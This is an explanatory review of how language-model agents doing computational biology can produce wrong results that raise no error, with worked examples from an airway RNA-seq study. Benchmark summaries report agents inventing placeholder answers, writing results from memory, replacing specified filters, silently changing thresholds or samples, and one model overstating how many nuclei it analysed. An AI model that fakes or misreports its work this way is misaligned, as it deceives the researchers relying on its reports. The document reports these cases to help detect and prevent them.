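# Silent analysis errors when language-model agents run computational biology research

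## What silent analysis errors are and where agents can make them

Computational biology uses software to turn measurements of genes, cells and proteins into findings. One experiment can produce hundreds of millions of short genetic sequences, and a researcher needs a chain of programs to draw a biological conclusion from them. Language-model agents can now write and run that chain. An agent here is a language model that plans an analysis, writes and runs the code, reads the output and decides what to do next. A silent analysis error is a mistake that materially changes the result even though the code finishes and nothing the user receives indicates a problem.

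Silent analysis errors existed before agents, and Ang, Lipovich and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics*, treat many of them as established problems in bioinformatics. The new risk, in their view, is that one system may plan, run, interpret and report an analysis, so an early wrong choice can pass through every later step before anyone else looks at it.

### From sequencing reads to a conclusion

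A study of asthma treatment shows the steps that most gene-expression analyses share. Glucocorticoids are steroids that calm inflammation, and many people with asthma inhale them. In *RNA-Seq Transcriptome Profiling Identifies CRISPLD2 as a Glucocorticoid Responsive Gene* (2014), Himes, Jiang and colleagues looked for genes whose activity these drugs raise or lower in airway muscle. They took muscle cells from four donors, treated some of each donor's cells with the glucocorticoid dexamethasone for 18 hours, gave the rest a control solution, and sequenced the RNA from both. A cell makes RNA copies of its active genes, so the amount of RNA from a gene indicates how active that gene is.

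The sequencing produced an average of 58.9 million reads per sample. A read is a short stretch of sequence with no label for the gene it came from. Alignment software therefore compares each read with a reference genome to find where it fits, and it placed about 83% of them. An annotation file lists where each gene lies on that genome. Counting the reads that fall inside each gene gives a count table, with a row for each gene and a column for each sample. *RNA-Seq workflow* (Love, Anders and colleagues, 2015), which uses the same data to teach the method, warns of a common mistake at this step. If a chromosome is named "1" in the alignment files but "chr1" in the annotation, the program may count no reads.

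The next step is normalization, which makes samples comparable. The samples in the airway study ranged from 44.2 to 71.3 million reads, so a gene that was equally active in the smallest and largest samples would have about 60% more reads in the largest. The simplest correction divides each count by the sample's total and multiplies by a fixed number. An analyst can also normalize the data twice by mistake. DESeq2, a widely used statistics package, adjusts for the size of each sample internally and needs raw counts to estimate how precise each measurement is, so Love and colleagues say never to give it normalized counts.

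Differential expression analysis tests which genes are more or less active in one condition than in another. Testing thousands of genes at the usual 5% threshold would yield hundreds of false positives by chance. Himes and colleagues applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives in the final list, and 316 genes passed. One was *CRISPLD2*, whose average level rose from 7.89 to 51.17 units, or about 6.5-fold.

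An enrichment analysis then tests whether such a list holds more members of a known pathway or category than expected by chance. The software has to calculate what chance would give from a background set, meaning the genes that could have entered the list. The 316 genes were enriched for categories such as the material between cells, blood-vessel development and the response to hormones. In their conclusion, Himes and colleagues named *CRISPLD2* as a candidate gene for how patients respond to asthma drugs. A separate laboratory method confirmed the rise in the gene's RNA, and a protein measurement also showed an increase. An agent that works only with the files cannot make such laboratory checks.

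These steps form a pipeline, in which each step uses the output of earlier ones. A wrong annotation file distorts the count table, and then the gene list, the pathways and the findings reported in the abstract.

### What the agent decides

An agent works through a pipeline in a loop. It plans the steps, writes code for one of them, runs it, reads the output, fixes the code if something went wrong, and moves on to the next. At the end it writes a report. The harness, which is the software around the model that lets it run commands and use tools, can be simple. For *BixBench3*, a test built from 20 published studies, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) gave each model a command line, a Python interpreter, a text editor, a way to request web access and a command for submitting the answer. The average attempt took 695 turns of the model, far more than most supervisors would want to read.

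With older automation, people made these decisions. *Agentic genomics* (Corpas, Guio and Fatumo, 2026) points out that a workflow manager such as Nextflow runs a sequence that a developer fixed in advance, and that a chatbot that drafts a script leaves the user to run it and judge the output. An agent chooses tools and settings during the analysis and decides how to respond to errors. In the airway study, the choices would be roughly as follows.

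| Stage of the loop | Task in the airway study | Scientific decision |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Set the comparison and the order of steps | Whether to compare treated and untreated cells within each donor |
| Write code | Specify the alignment, counting and test | Genome version, annotation, filters, statistical model |
| Run | Execute the commands | None, if the commands follow the plan |
| Read output | Inspect alignment rates and plots of the samples | Whether a sample is good enough to keep |
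| Repair | Respond to an error or an empty result | None for a wrong file path; a real one for a new threshold, sample set or reference |
| Report | Write up genes and pathways | Which results to show and how strongly to word them |

As of late 2026, researchers can delegate this loop to several kinds of system. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode are general coding agents, which *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) ran on biological data with 12 models. Biomedical agents such as Biomni and Claude Science combine a model with biological databases and tools, while CellAtria, from the drug company AstraZeneca, runs a standard pipeline for single-cell data. Autonomous discovery systems do more of the research. Robin proposed a treatment for an eye disease through repeated rounds of analysis and laboratory experiments, and Kosmos has produced findings in fields from metabolomics to neuroscience.

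### When a repair changes the finding

Much of an agent's usefulness comes from fixing errors automatically, and most of these fixes are harmless. Corpas and colleagues sketch a case in which an agent is aligning a family's DNA when the aligner rejects its index, a lookup file for the genome, because the format is wrong. The agent rebuilds the index and continues, and neither the error nor the fix should affect the biological result.

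Suppose the airway analysis stops because one treated sample has a corrupt file. Dropping that sample lets the code finish, but it leaves one donor without a treated sample. A paired test then has three donors instead of four, and genes near the cut-off may enter or leave the list. An agent could also respond to an empty gene list by loosening the threshold, or to mismatched gene names by downloading the annotation for another genome version. Each of these changes removes the error message, which was the only thing that would have prompted a person to check. Ang and colleagues count fixing a malformed command or a missing dependency as maintenance, but changing a filter, a genome version or a statistical contrast as a scientific decision. If the system keeps only the last successful run, the reader cannot see what else the agent tried.

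Some harnesses encourage the wrong sort of repair. SpaCellAgent, which Wang, Chi and colleagues (2026) ran mainly on the model DeepSeek-V3, reconstructs how cells develop from one type into another. One of its component agents is instructed to fail statistically insignificant results (for example, when all p-values exceed 0.05) and propose specific parameter adjustments. This is a sensible guard against broken runs, but it also treats "no effect", a legitimate answer in biology, as a fault. If there were no effect to find, and each of five attempts had an independent 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. Attempts on the same data are not independent, so the real figure would usually be lower, though still above 5%. SpaCellAgent also stores successful fixes for reuse in later tasks, so a bad adjustment could be applied to other datasets.

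A harness can instead restrict which repairs an agent makes. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a data analysis system that may rewrite a failed database query but rejects any rewrite that draws on different data sources. It also records both versions of the query. The restriction on sources would stop an agent from swapping in a different reference table, but would not by itself stop it from changing a threshold within the same table.

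When a restricted environment keeps an agent from using the standard method, disclosing the substitute matters as much as the restriction itself. In one run from *PersonaScienceBench* (2026), an agent found that limma, a standard package for differential expression, was missing and could not be installed. It proposed a simpler statistical model in Python and told the user that this was an alternative. The results could differ because the simpler model does not use information from other genes to stabilize each gene's estimate, as limma does, but the user knew about the change and could refuse it.

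### What counts as a silent error

An error is silent when three conditions hold together:

1. The code finishes.
2. A mistake in the analysis has materially changed the result.
3. Nothing delivered to the user signals a problem.

*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) uses a similar triple for the databases that agents consult. In its example, a database returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent presents them as "the records". Its version is slightly broader because it requires only that the returned information be insufficient for the task, whether or not the final conclusion is wrong.

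A mislabeled column in the airway study could lead an agent to make a silent error. The study's table of top genes gives *CRISPLD2* a value of 2.70 under the heading "Ln[Fold Change]", which means the natural logarithm. However, the expression levels in the same row, 7.89 and 51.17, have a ratio of 6.5, and 2.70 is the base-2 logarithm of 6.5. The wrong heading doesn't affect the list of genes, but an agent that reused the table and followed the heading would report a nearly fifteenfold rise instead of a 6.5-fold one. Its code would still finish, and its user would have no reason to doubt the number.

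Real cases can be less clear-cut. *BIABench* (2026), a test on microscope images, describes a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol said it had finished analyzing 1,609 cell nuclei. The table it delivered held 266, while the reference had 2,062. The model also ranked the experimental conditions incorrectly, which reversed the biological conclusion. A user who counted the table's rows would have caught the mismatch, but the closing message gave no reason to count them. It therefore seems fair to call the error silent, though the third condition for a silent error depends on how closely one expects users to look.

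A loud failure produces a visible sign, such as a crash, an error message or a missing file. In *microbiONT*, Chen, Lu and Ho (2026) found that their assistant, built on the model Llama 3.1, sometimes invented command options that do not exist, which the terminal rejects at once. A valid command that applies an unsuitable method runs without any warning, and they consider this the greater danger. Changing a tool's code can turn a silent error into a loud one. When given an empty file, an early version of a drug-response tool in ClawBio, a library of analysis routines for agents, returned "all-normal" results and recommended dosages for 51 drugs. The developers changed the tool after an outside audit, and Corpas and colleagues report that it now halts with an error. Agents themselves are also more likely to respond to loud failures. In the tests of *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), they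 treated explicit tool errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but plausible wrong values in only 58.8%.

A defensible choice is one on which competent analysts may differ, and it is not an error even if it changes the result. Himes and colleagues estimated gene activity with the program Cufflinks and one set of gene annotations. Love and colleagues, working from the same experiment, counted reads against another set and tested the counts. The two methods need not produce the same 316 genes, and neither team made a mistake. This complicates grading an agent against an expert. When Su, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *BioMaster*, had five novices use their agent system, its top differentially expressed genes overlapped with an expert's by roughly 85%, and most of the disagreement in the study came from settings such as filtering thresholds. Some of those settings may have been wrong and others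 merely different, and an overlap score cannot distinguish between them.

Shaked and Nagisetty found agents that filled answer files with placeholder data or wrote whole answers from memory. They also found agents that analysed the real data but replaced the specified statistical filter with their own. Replacing the filter can produce a silent error in the strict sense. Invented output may be just as hard to notice, but the remedy is different. It has no analysis behind it, so a reviewer has to establish that a computation took place before checking whether it was correct.

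### How many errors remain after checking

Suppose that a share *e* of all analyses contains an error, and that checking catches a share *c* of those. Suppose also that the checkers discard what they catch and never reject a correct analysis. Out of every 100 analyses, 100*ec* then drop out and 100*e*(1 − *c*) wrong ones slip through. The share of wrong results among those accepted is

*e*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ec*).

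With *e* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.5, this gives 0.15/0.85, or about 18%. Both inputs are illustrative values rather than measurements, but *e* could reach 0.3 even if no single step were done carelessly. If each of five steps in a pipeline had an independent 7% chance of a material error, about 30% of analyses would contain at least one.

Catching half the errors reduces the share of wrong results among those people use by less than half, because the discarded analyses also drop out of the total. To bring that share down to 5% from the same starting point, checking would have to catch about 88% of the errors. False alarms raise the share. If checkers caught half the errors but also threw out a tenth of the correct analyses, it would be 19% instead of 18%.

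Automatic repair complicates this calculation because it turns crashed runs into finished ones, and a high completion rate is easy to mistake for a low *e*. BioMaster completed 47 of 49 workflows, but Su and colleagues counted a workflow as a success if it executed, and they state that they did not assess biological validity. A crashed run adds nothing to the pool of accepted results, but a repaired run adds a right or wrong answer, depending on what the agent changed to make it run.

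## How code can run without complaint and give a wrong result

A program stops when it encounters input it cannot process, such as a missing file or a word in place of a number. It cannot check whether position 101 is the position the researcher meant, or whether 2,500 cells came from 2,500 people or from five. Seven well-documented faults go undetected for this reason, and each produces a different kind of false claim about biology.

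### Coordinates that point to the wrong base

Researchers describe a place on a chromosome by counting bases, the letters of DNA, from one end. Most people would number the first base 1 and take "bases 5 to 10" to include both ends. BED, a common text format for lists of genome regions, numbers the first base 0 and excludes the end position, so that a region's length is its end minus its start. A variant at base 101 therefore has to appear in a BED file as 100–101, and a script that writes 101–102 points to base 102 instead.

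Nearly every pipeline has to convert between coordinates that start at 0 and coordinates that start at 1. The UCSC Genome Browser, a website for viewing genomes, uses 1-based coordinates on its pages and 0-based coordinates in its database tables. Oxbow's *Coordinate conventions*, part of the documentation for a library that reads genomic files, lists SAM, VCF and GFF (the usual formats for aligned reads, variants and genes) as 1-based, and BED and BigWig as 0-based. Confusing the two conventions can shift a position from 101 to 102, but programs raise no error because both are real positions on the chromosome.

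Careful people also get this wrong. In a comment on the browser's guide to its coordinates, a reader argued that a variant at base 11008 of chromosome 1 should be written "chr1 11008 11009" in BED, because the format's official description excludes the end base from the region. A member of the browser's staff replied that those numbers refer to base 11009.

A one-base coordinate error can hide a cancer mutation. The best-known mutation in the gene *BRAF* changes one letter of a three-letter codon from T to A, so that GTG becomes GAG and the protein gets glutamate in place of valine. ClinVar's *NM_004333.6(BRAF):c.1799T>A (p.Val600Glu)*, an entry in a public database of human variants, puts it at base 140753336 of chromosome 7. BED counts start positions from zero, so its start column would hold 140753335. If a script treats that number as counted from one, it lands on the codon's third letter,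 because the cell reads *BRAF* in the direction of decreasing coordinates. An A there gives GTA, which still codes for valine. Unless the program compares the stated original letter with the reference genome, the report will list a major cancer mutation as having no effect on the protein.

Mismatched genome versions cause much larger shifts. When researchers correct the human reference genome, any sequence they add or remove changes the numbering of everything after it. The same ClinVar entry puts the *BRAF* mutation at 140453136 in the older version, GRCh37, 300,200 bases from its position in GRCh38. *Genome build information is an essential part of genomic track files* measured the problem across the genome by cutting GRCh37 into about 3.1 million pieces of 1,000 bases and converting their coordinates to GRCh38. The conversion failed for 7.7% of the pieces. Of the rest, only 0.65% kept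 the same coordinates, and most moved by more than 30,000 bases.

GRCh37 and GRCh38, two versions of the human reference genome, use the same chromosome names and nearly the same chromosome lengths, so a program can look up a GRCh37 position in a GRCh38 gene list and usually return a result. That result may be a neighboring gene or no gene at all. A study could then link a disease to an unrelated gene.

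### Genes that disappear when tables are joined

Analysts often have to combine a count table from one program with gene names or pathways from a database. A join does this by matching the rows of the two tables on a shared identifier. An inner join drops rows that have no match. In the tidyverse, a popular set of R packages for handling tables, it does so without an error unless the user requests one. The tidyverse documentation advises against inner joins in most analyses because it is "too easy to lose observations". A left join keeps the unmatched rows and fills their gaps with missing values, which helps only if no later line of code deletes rows with missing values.

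Version suffixes are a frequent cause of failed matches. The genome database Ensembl gives each gene and each transcript (an RNA copy of a gene) a stable identifier, plus a version number that goes up whenever the record changes. *Ensembl core software resources* describes a transcript whose record grew longer between releases 84 and 85, which changed its version but not its identifier. Many files add the version to the identifier after a dot. A join compares identifiers as text, so one ending in ".2" does not match the same identifier without the suffix.

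If no identifiers match, the error is usually obvious. The R package tximport sums transcript measurements into one value per gene and needs a table that maps transcripts to genes. In *tximport with versioned identifiers*, a support forum question, the package found no matches and stopped with an error message that included advice to check the annotation.

When only some transcripts match the lookup table, tximport prints a one-line message and continues. In *Many transcripts missing from tx2gene created from Ensembl GTF file*, Nicholas described a run in which tximport printed "transcripts missing from tx2gene: 135227" and summarized the rest. The user's code had deleted every transcript without a gene name from the table. The user suspected that most of the missing transcripts were long non-coding RNAs, one of the two kinds of RNA the project was meant to study. An agent would see the same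 line among pages of output. If it left the line out of its report, the gene table would look complete to its user.

Spreadsheet software can corrupt gene names before any code runs. Under default settings, Excel turns *SEPT2* into "2-Sep" and *MARCH1* into "1-Mar" (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016, *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*). An agent that never opens Excel can still load a table that someone else saved with these errors. Sometimes the original name can't be recovered from the date, because *MARC1* and *MARCH1* both become "1-Mar".

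Most of the lost genes also belong to just two families, which distorts the biological results. *Gene Updater* (Koh, Ooi and colleagues, 2022) lists 28 human gene names that Excel turns into dates. Thirteen belong to the septins, which help cells divide, and eleven to the MARCH family, which tags proteins for destruction. Pathway tools ignore the dates, so an analysis may miss a treatment's effect on the septins' role in cell division. The official naming committee has since renamed these genes (*SEPT2* is now *SEPTIN2*), which protects new files but means their gene names no longer match those in older files. *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis* (Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann, 2026) reports that 14.4% of the gene names on one widely used chip for measuring DNA methylation, a chemical mark on genes, changed within eight years.

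Sample identifiers can also be mismatched, sometimes with worse results. Bioconductor, the project that distributes DESeq2, teaches the package with a fruit-fly dataset whose count table lists four untreated samples and then three treated ones. The sample sheet lists the treated samples first, and its names differ slightly ("treated1fb" instead of "treated1"). DESeq2 does not match the columns to the samples automatically. If an agent makes the names agree by copying those in the sample sheet onto the count table in order, the "treated" group will consist of three untreated samples, and the "untreated" group will contain one untreated sample and all three treated ones.

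### A comparison that runs backwards

Differential expression software reports a change as the ratio of one group to a reference group, usually on a logarithmic scale where positive means higher than the reference. Unless the user names the reference, R uses the group whose label comes first alphabetically. This gives the intended result for "control" and "treated", but with "treated" and "untreated" it makes the treated samples the reference and reverses every sign in the table.

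If the groups were reversed, the airway study's table would give *CRISPLD2* a value of −2.70 instead of 2.70, turning its 6.5-fold rise into a fall to about 15% of the untreated level. The p-values and the list of significant genes would stay the same, so the results would still pass a check on the number of genes found or on whether known steroid-responsive genes are among them. The report would list the pathways that the drug activates as ones it suppresses, and a researcher looking for a drug to reduce a gene's expression might choose one that increases it.

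Bioconductor documents this default and tells users to set the reference themselves. Its *Standard workflow*, from a newer release, still notes that the control should be the first level. DESeq2 also prints the direction of the comparison above its results. One user who noticed this line did not know why the software had chosen that order and asked about it on the support forum, in *Condition shown as 'Untreated vs. Treated' in output of results() in DESeq2*. However, the line is not part of the table, so it is missing from a saved spreadsheet, where the column heading is just "log2FoldChange".

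Renaming group labels can make correct code give a wrong result when the code uses the alphabetically first label as the reference. "Auxin_00min" comes before "Auxin_20min", so the untreated group is the reference. If the labels are changed to "Control" and "Auxin", the treated group becomes the reference. A line that sets the reference may not fix this, because the R command returns a corrected copy and the original stays unchanged if the code doesn't store that copy.

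### Many cells from a few people

Pseudoreplication means treating repeated measurements of one subject as if they came from independent subjects. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* illustrates it with two rats, each measured ten times, and tests whether they come from a population with an average of 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a p-value of 0.00000027, while using a sample size of two rats gives 0.287. Both calculations use the same measurements and run without an error message.

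Single-cell sequencing makes the mistake very tempting, because one blood or tissue sample yields hundreds or thousands of cells, each with its own column in the table. The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let the activity of a gene in cell *j* from donor *i* be

*Y*ᵢⱼ = μ + *b*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ,

where μ is the overall average, *b*ᵢ is the amount by which this donor differs from it, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the cell's own variation. If these two sources of variation are independent, with variances σ_b² and σ_e², the total variance is σ² = σ_b² + σ_e². The share that comes from differences between donors is ρ = σ_b²/σ², which is also the correlation between two cells of the same donor.

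Averaging *m* cells from one donor shrinks the variation between cells but leaves the donor's own difference as it was:

Var(average) = σ_b² + σ_e²/*m* = (σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

A test that treats the cells as independent uses only σ²/*m*, so it underestimates the variance by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With 500 cells per donor and a modest ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 499 × 0.05, or about 26. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is about five times too small. A test at the usual 5% level reports a difference when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Here that threshold is only 1.96/5.1, or 0.38, true standard errors, so when no difference exists, the test still reports one about 70% of the time.

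Hafner, Sturm and colleagues (2025) derive the same factor in *Single-cell differential expression analysis between conditions within nested settings* and get about 50 for 1,000 cells per sample. Sequencing more cells per sample raises the false-positive rate and adds little information. At ρ = 0.05, 500 cells from one donor carry about as much information as 19 independent cells, and more cells from that donor can't raise that number above 20.

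Simulations give similar rates. In *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies*, Zimmerman, Espeland and Langefeld (2021) simulated two groups of five people, with about 500 cells per person and no difference between the groups. Methods that treated the cells as independent gave false positives in 70.5% to 86.2% of tests. Methods that included the person in the model, or combined each person's cells into one value, did so in 2.3% to 10.4%. With 40 people in each group, the rates for methods that treated cells as independent were about as high.

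Zimmerman and colleagues also tried treating each person as a batch, subtracting the differences between people, and then testing the cells, a repair that an agent might well suggest. The false-positive rate was still 80.3%. The subtraction removes the variation between people, which the test needs to estimate how far two groups would differ by chance.

An analysis that ignores which person each cell came from can conclude that a disease or drug changes the expression of hundreds of genes, when the difference may only reflect which few people happened to be in each group. *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression* reproduced this error by randomly assigning simulated samples to a "control" or "treatment" group. Methods that ignored which sample each cell came from found hundreds of changed genes, even though there was no treatment.

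Pseudoreplication can also point to the wrong type of cell, because the most abundant types give the most falsely precise tests. *Avoiding false discoveries in single-cell RNA-seq by revisiting the first Alzheimer's disease dataset* reanalyzed the first single-cell dataset on the disease and found 96% of the changed genes in microglia, the brain's immune cells. The original analysis had found only 3% there and most of the rest in neurons, which are much more numerous. A laboratory deciding which cells to study next would have chosen differently depending on which analysis it read.

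### A pathway compared with the wrong genes

The result of an enrichment analysis can change with the background set, even when the gene list stays the same. Suppose an experiment selects 500 genes, of which 10 belong to some pathway. If the background has *N* genes and *K* of them are in the pathway, the expected number in the list is 500 × *K*/*N*. The probability of finding at least 10 by chance is

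*p* = Σ C(*K*, *i*) × C(*N* − *K*, 500 − *i*) / C(*N*, 500), summed over *i* = 10, 11, 12 and so on,

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Both rows of the table below use this formula and the same 500 genes.

| Background set | Pathway genes in it | Expected in the list | Found | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 genes | 200 | 5 | 10 | about 0.03 |
| The 10,000 genes expressed in the tissue | 180 | 9 | 10 | about 0.4 |

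Only the lower row is the right comparison, because a gene that is inactive in the tissue gives no reads and could never have entered the list. In this example, the tissue expresses 90% of the pathway's genes but only half of all genes, so even 500 expressed genes picked at random would seem enriched for the pathway when compared with the whole genome. In a study of airway muscle, comparing with the whole genome might lead to the conclusion that a drug acts on muscle pathways, when the enrichment only reflects that the sample was muscle.

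The wrong background can also hide a real effect. Suppose the tissue expresses only 60 of another pathway's 200 genes, and 7 of the pathway's genes are in the list. With expressed genes as the background, one would expect 3 by chance, and *p* is about 0.03. With all genes as the background, one would expect 5, and *p* rises above 0.2. A stricter threshold therefore can't correct for the wrong background, because it removes some false pathways but doesn't recover the missing ones. *Transcriptomics for Clinical and Experimental Biology Research* found both problems when it compared one list of 729 genes with four backgrounds.

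How much this matters varies from one dataset to another, and Bora and colleagues note that its severity is contentious. Their own example, leukemia cells treated with the drug azacitidine, shows a large effect. They found 207 significant pathways with the detected genes as background, and 601 additional ones with all annotated genes. In their simulations, the wrong background made some pathways significant in all 100 runs, including pathways related to cancer. Across seven other RNA datasets, the results with the two backgrounds were on average only 44% similar, according to Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022), in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*. (The measure is the number of pathways the two results share, divided by the number in either.)

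The software raises no error because a whole-genome background is a legitimate input. It can be the right choice for a study of DNA variants, where the method can detect a change in almost any gene. Wijesooriya and colleagues point out that some popular web tools do not accept a background list. An agent that calls one of these tools therefore cannot supply the correct background.

### Data that choose the question and then answer it

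A p-value is based on the assumption that the analyst chose the comparison before looking at the data. Single-cell analysis often breaks this assumption. A program groups cells with similar gene activity into clusters, and the analyst then uses the same measurements to test which genes differ between the clusters, in order to name each cluster as a cell type.

Suppose 100 cells are all of one type, and one gene's activity across them follows a bell curve. A clustering program set to find two groups splits them down the middle, into 50 cells with high values and 50 with low ones. The averages of the two halves differ by 1.6 standard deviations, and the standard deviation within each half is only 0.6 times that of the full set. An ordinary t-test gives a *t* of about 13 and a p-value below 10⁻²⁰. A researcher relying on this test would wrongly report a new cell type and a marker gene for it.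 Real clustering uses thousands of genes at once, so the effect on any one gene is usually smaller, but in the same direction. Correcting for multiple tests does not solve the problem, because the p-values being corrected are already far too small.

Ang and colleagues describe several forms of circular reasoning. An analyst may use the same marker genes to assign a cell's identity and to confirm it, or choose patient subgroups based on survival and then test whether survival differs between them. An agent can also make its analysis circular by repeatedly adjusting its settings until a cluster looks coherent.

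Data leakage is the use of information from the test data while building a predictive model. Cross-validation should prevent it. The analyst divides the patients into parts, fits the model on all parts but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. But leakage still occurs if the analyst first uses all the patients to choose the genes for the model.

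Suppose 50 patients are randomly labelled, 25 as "responders" and 25 as "non-responders", and 10,000 genes have nothing to do with the labels. About 20 genes will still differ between the groups at *p* < 0.002, each by at least 0.87 standard deviations in this sample. If the genes are independent, adding up all 20 separates the groups by about 0.87 × √20, or 3.9, standard deviations, and a cut-off halfway between them classifies some 97% of these patients correctly. Cross-validation would give a similar figure, because the genes were chosen using data from all 50 patients, including those left out of each fit. The model would be published as a blood test that predicts who responds to treatment, but it would be right only half the time on new patients.

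Neither case raises an error, because a test function receives two columns of numbers and no record of how the analyst produced them. The correct analysis calls the same functions but repeats the gene selection within each round of cross-validation, using only that round's training data.

### Treatment and batch as the same thing

A batch is a set of samples processed together, on the same day or with the same chemicals. Batches often differ in thousands of genes for purely technical reasons. An analyst can usually correct for this by adding the batch to the statistical model if each batch contains samples from every condition. The airway study had a similar safeguard against differences between donors because each donor supplied both treated and untreated cells.

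The correction is impossible when batch and condition coincide. In an example from Bioconductor's documentation, two samples of condition A are in batch 1 and two samples of condition B in batch 2. The model for a gene's level is

level = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if batch 2) + β₂ × (1 if condition B),

and for these four samples the two brackets always hold the same number. The data determine only the sum β₁ + β₂. A doubling due entirely to the drug and a doubling due entirely to a new batch of chemicals would look exactly alike.

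If one technician processed all the treated samples and another processed all the controls, a DESeq2 model that includes both batch and condition stops with the message "the model matrix is not full rank". The easiest fix is to delete "batch" from the model formula. The code then runs and attributes the whole difference between the groups to the drug. Replicates within a batch tend to agree closely, so the p-values may be very small, and the report might list hundreds of genes as drug-responsive when they responded to the change of technician. Bioconductor's guidance is also to remove the batch term, but the analyst must then either assume there is no batch effect, which the guidance calls highly unlikely, or repeat the experiment with the conditions balanced across batches. If an agent deletes the term without mentioning that assumption, the error message disappears and the problem goes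 unreported.

Removing the batch term is sometimes harmless. In a second example from the documentation, batch 1 holds two samples each of conditions A and B, and batch 2 holds only condition C. The full model fails with the same message. Without the batch term, the comparison of A with B is sound because all four samples come from one batch, but any comparison with C still mixes biological differences with differences in chemistry between the batches. The code and output format are the same for both kinds of comparison. If the sample sheet has no batch column, no message appears.

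### Where each fault becomes visible

The seven faults differ in what a reviewer would have to look at to find them.

| Evidence needed | Fault | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| The code | Reversed comparison | No line sets the reference group |
| The code | Wrong background set | The enrichment step has no background list, or uses the whole genome |
| The code | Double use of data | Clustering or gene selection comes before the test and uses the same samples |
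| The data | Wrong coordinates or genome version | The letters listed for the variants do not match the reference genome |
| The data | Lost identifiers | The table has fewer rows after a join, or contains dates |
| Knowledge of the experiment | Pseudoreplication | Several cells or measurements came from one subject |
| Knowledge of the experiment | Confounded batches | The laboratory processed the conditions separately |

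Some of these boundaries are loose, because checking the code can also require looking at the data. If the code doesn't set a reference group, the result is wrong only when the labels sort in the wrong order, so a reviewer still needs to see the labels. A line that copies a position into a BED file may be right or wrong depending on whether the input file counts from 0 or 1, which the numbers alone don't show. The code for a join looks the same whether it loses no genes or half of them.

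Good records can make the last two faults detectable from the data. If the sample sheet lists each sample's donor and processing date, an agent or a reviewer can compare both with the condition. If the file holds only cell labels and the words "patient" and "control", nobody can tell from the code or data how many patients there were. Once the fault is found, a pseudoreplicated analysis with several donors in each group needs only a different test, but fully confounded batches need new samples.

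## How common such errors are in analyses done by people

Some of these errors can be detected in published files, and researchers have audited the files to count them. The rates range from a few percent to more than 90%, partly because some errors are easier to make than others and partly because the audits count different things.

### Corrupted gene names

Gene names that a spreadsheet has turned into dates are the easiest of these errors to count. Ziemann and colleagues used scripts to screen Excel files attached to papers published in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015, then opened every flagged file by hand. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel, 704 (19.6%) had at least one corrupted name. They also screened Excel files in the Gene Expression Omnibus (GEO), a public data archive, and found corrupted names in nearly 40% of the files with gene lists.

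The errors did not become rarer after the 2016 audit, though it drew wide attention and Ziemann's group had expected a decline. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, screened genomics papers from 2014 to 2020 and found corrupted names in 3,436 of the 11,117 that had gene lists in Excel, or 30.9%. The yearly rate stayed between 28% and 33%.

The rise from 19.6% to 30.9% is partly due to a newer script that also caught dates Excel had stored as five-digit numbers. These accounted for about 16% of the affected files the team examined, and without them the rate would be roughly 26%. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from sampling a wider range of journals, so the rise doesn't show that people became more careless. The 30.9% is a share of papers with a gene list in Excel, the only ones that could have the fault. The affected papers make up about 2% of all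 166,139 screened.

The official renaming of the most vulnerable human genes, announced in 2020, had not solved the problem two years later. Koh and colleagues examined files published in June 2022 and found date errors in 28 (35%) of the 81 that contained gene names. The sample is small and consists of files rather than papers, but the rate is no lower than before.

A newer audit checked the names of gene variants, the DNA changes that clinicians look up when diagnosing rare diseases. LabMedica's *Study Reveals Widespread Errors in Gene Variant Naming* (2026) reports that the audit covered 52 papers submitted to *Genetics in Medicine*, and Labmate Online's *Gene variant naming errors found in clinical genetics review* reports that every manuscript had naming errors. The audit counted imprecise and non-standard names as errors, and these make a variant hard to find in a database but do not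 necessarily refer to the wrong variant.

### Mislabeled samples

*Whose sample is it anyway?* (Toker, Feng and Pavlidis, 2016) looked for mislabeled samples by comparing the recorded sex of 4,160 human samples in 70 public datasets with the expression of three genes. Cells from women express *XIST*, while only cells from men express *KDM5D* and *RPS4Y1*. The expression of these genes did not match the recorded sex in 83 samples (2%), which were spread across 32 datasets (46%).

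A low rate per sample can still affect half of all studies, because the average dataset had 59 samples. If each sample had an independent 2% chance of a wrong label, about 70% of such datasets would contain at least one. The observed share is lower, presumably because mix-ups tend to occur together, as when swapping two tubes mislabels two samples in the same study.

Some of these contradictions could be typing errors in the record of a patient's sex, which would not matter if the analysis ignored sex. Toker and colleagues tested this with four datasets from different laboratories that had used the same collection of brains. A typing error in the shared record would have shown up in all four. Instead, two datasets had mismatches, for different people, and those people's samples looked correct in the other datasets. Most likely, somebody had mixed up the samples themselves, so a sample labeled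 as a patient's may really have come from a control.

Other teams have found similar rates. Grinberg (2015), in *Highlight report*, describes an audit by Lohr and colleagues that found wrong annotations in 40% of 45 datasets. *Large-scale labeling and assessment of sex bias in publicly available expression data* (2021) checked many more kinds of data and estimated that 2% of human samples and 52% of human studies were affected. The true rates must be higher, because the method misses swaps between two people of the same sex. Grinberg notes that such swaps make up about half of all mix-ups in a dataset with equal numbers of men and women, which would put the share of mislabeled samples closer to 4%.

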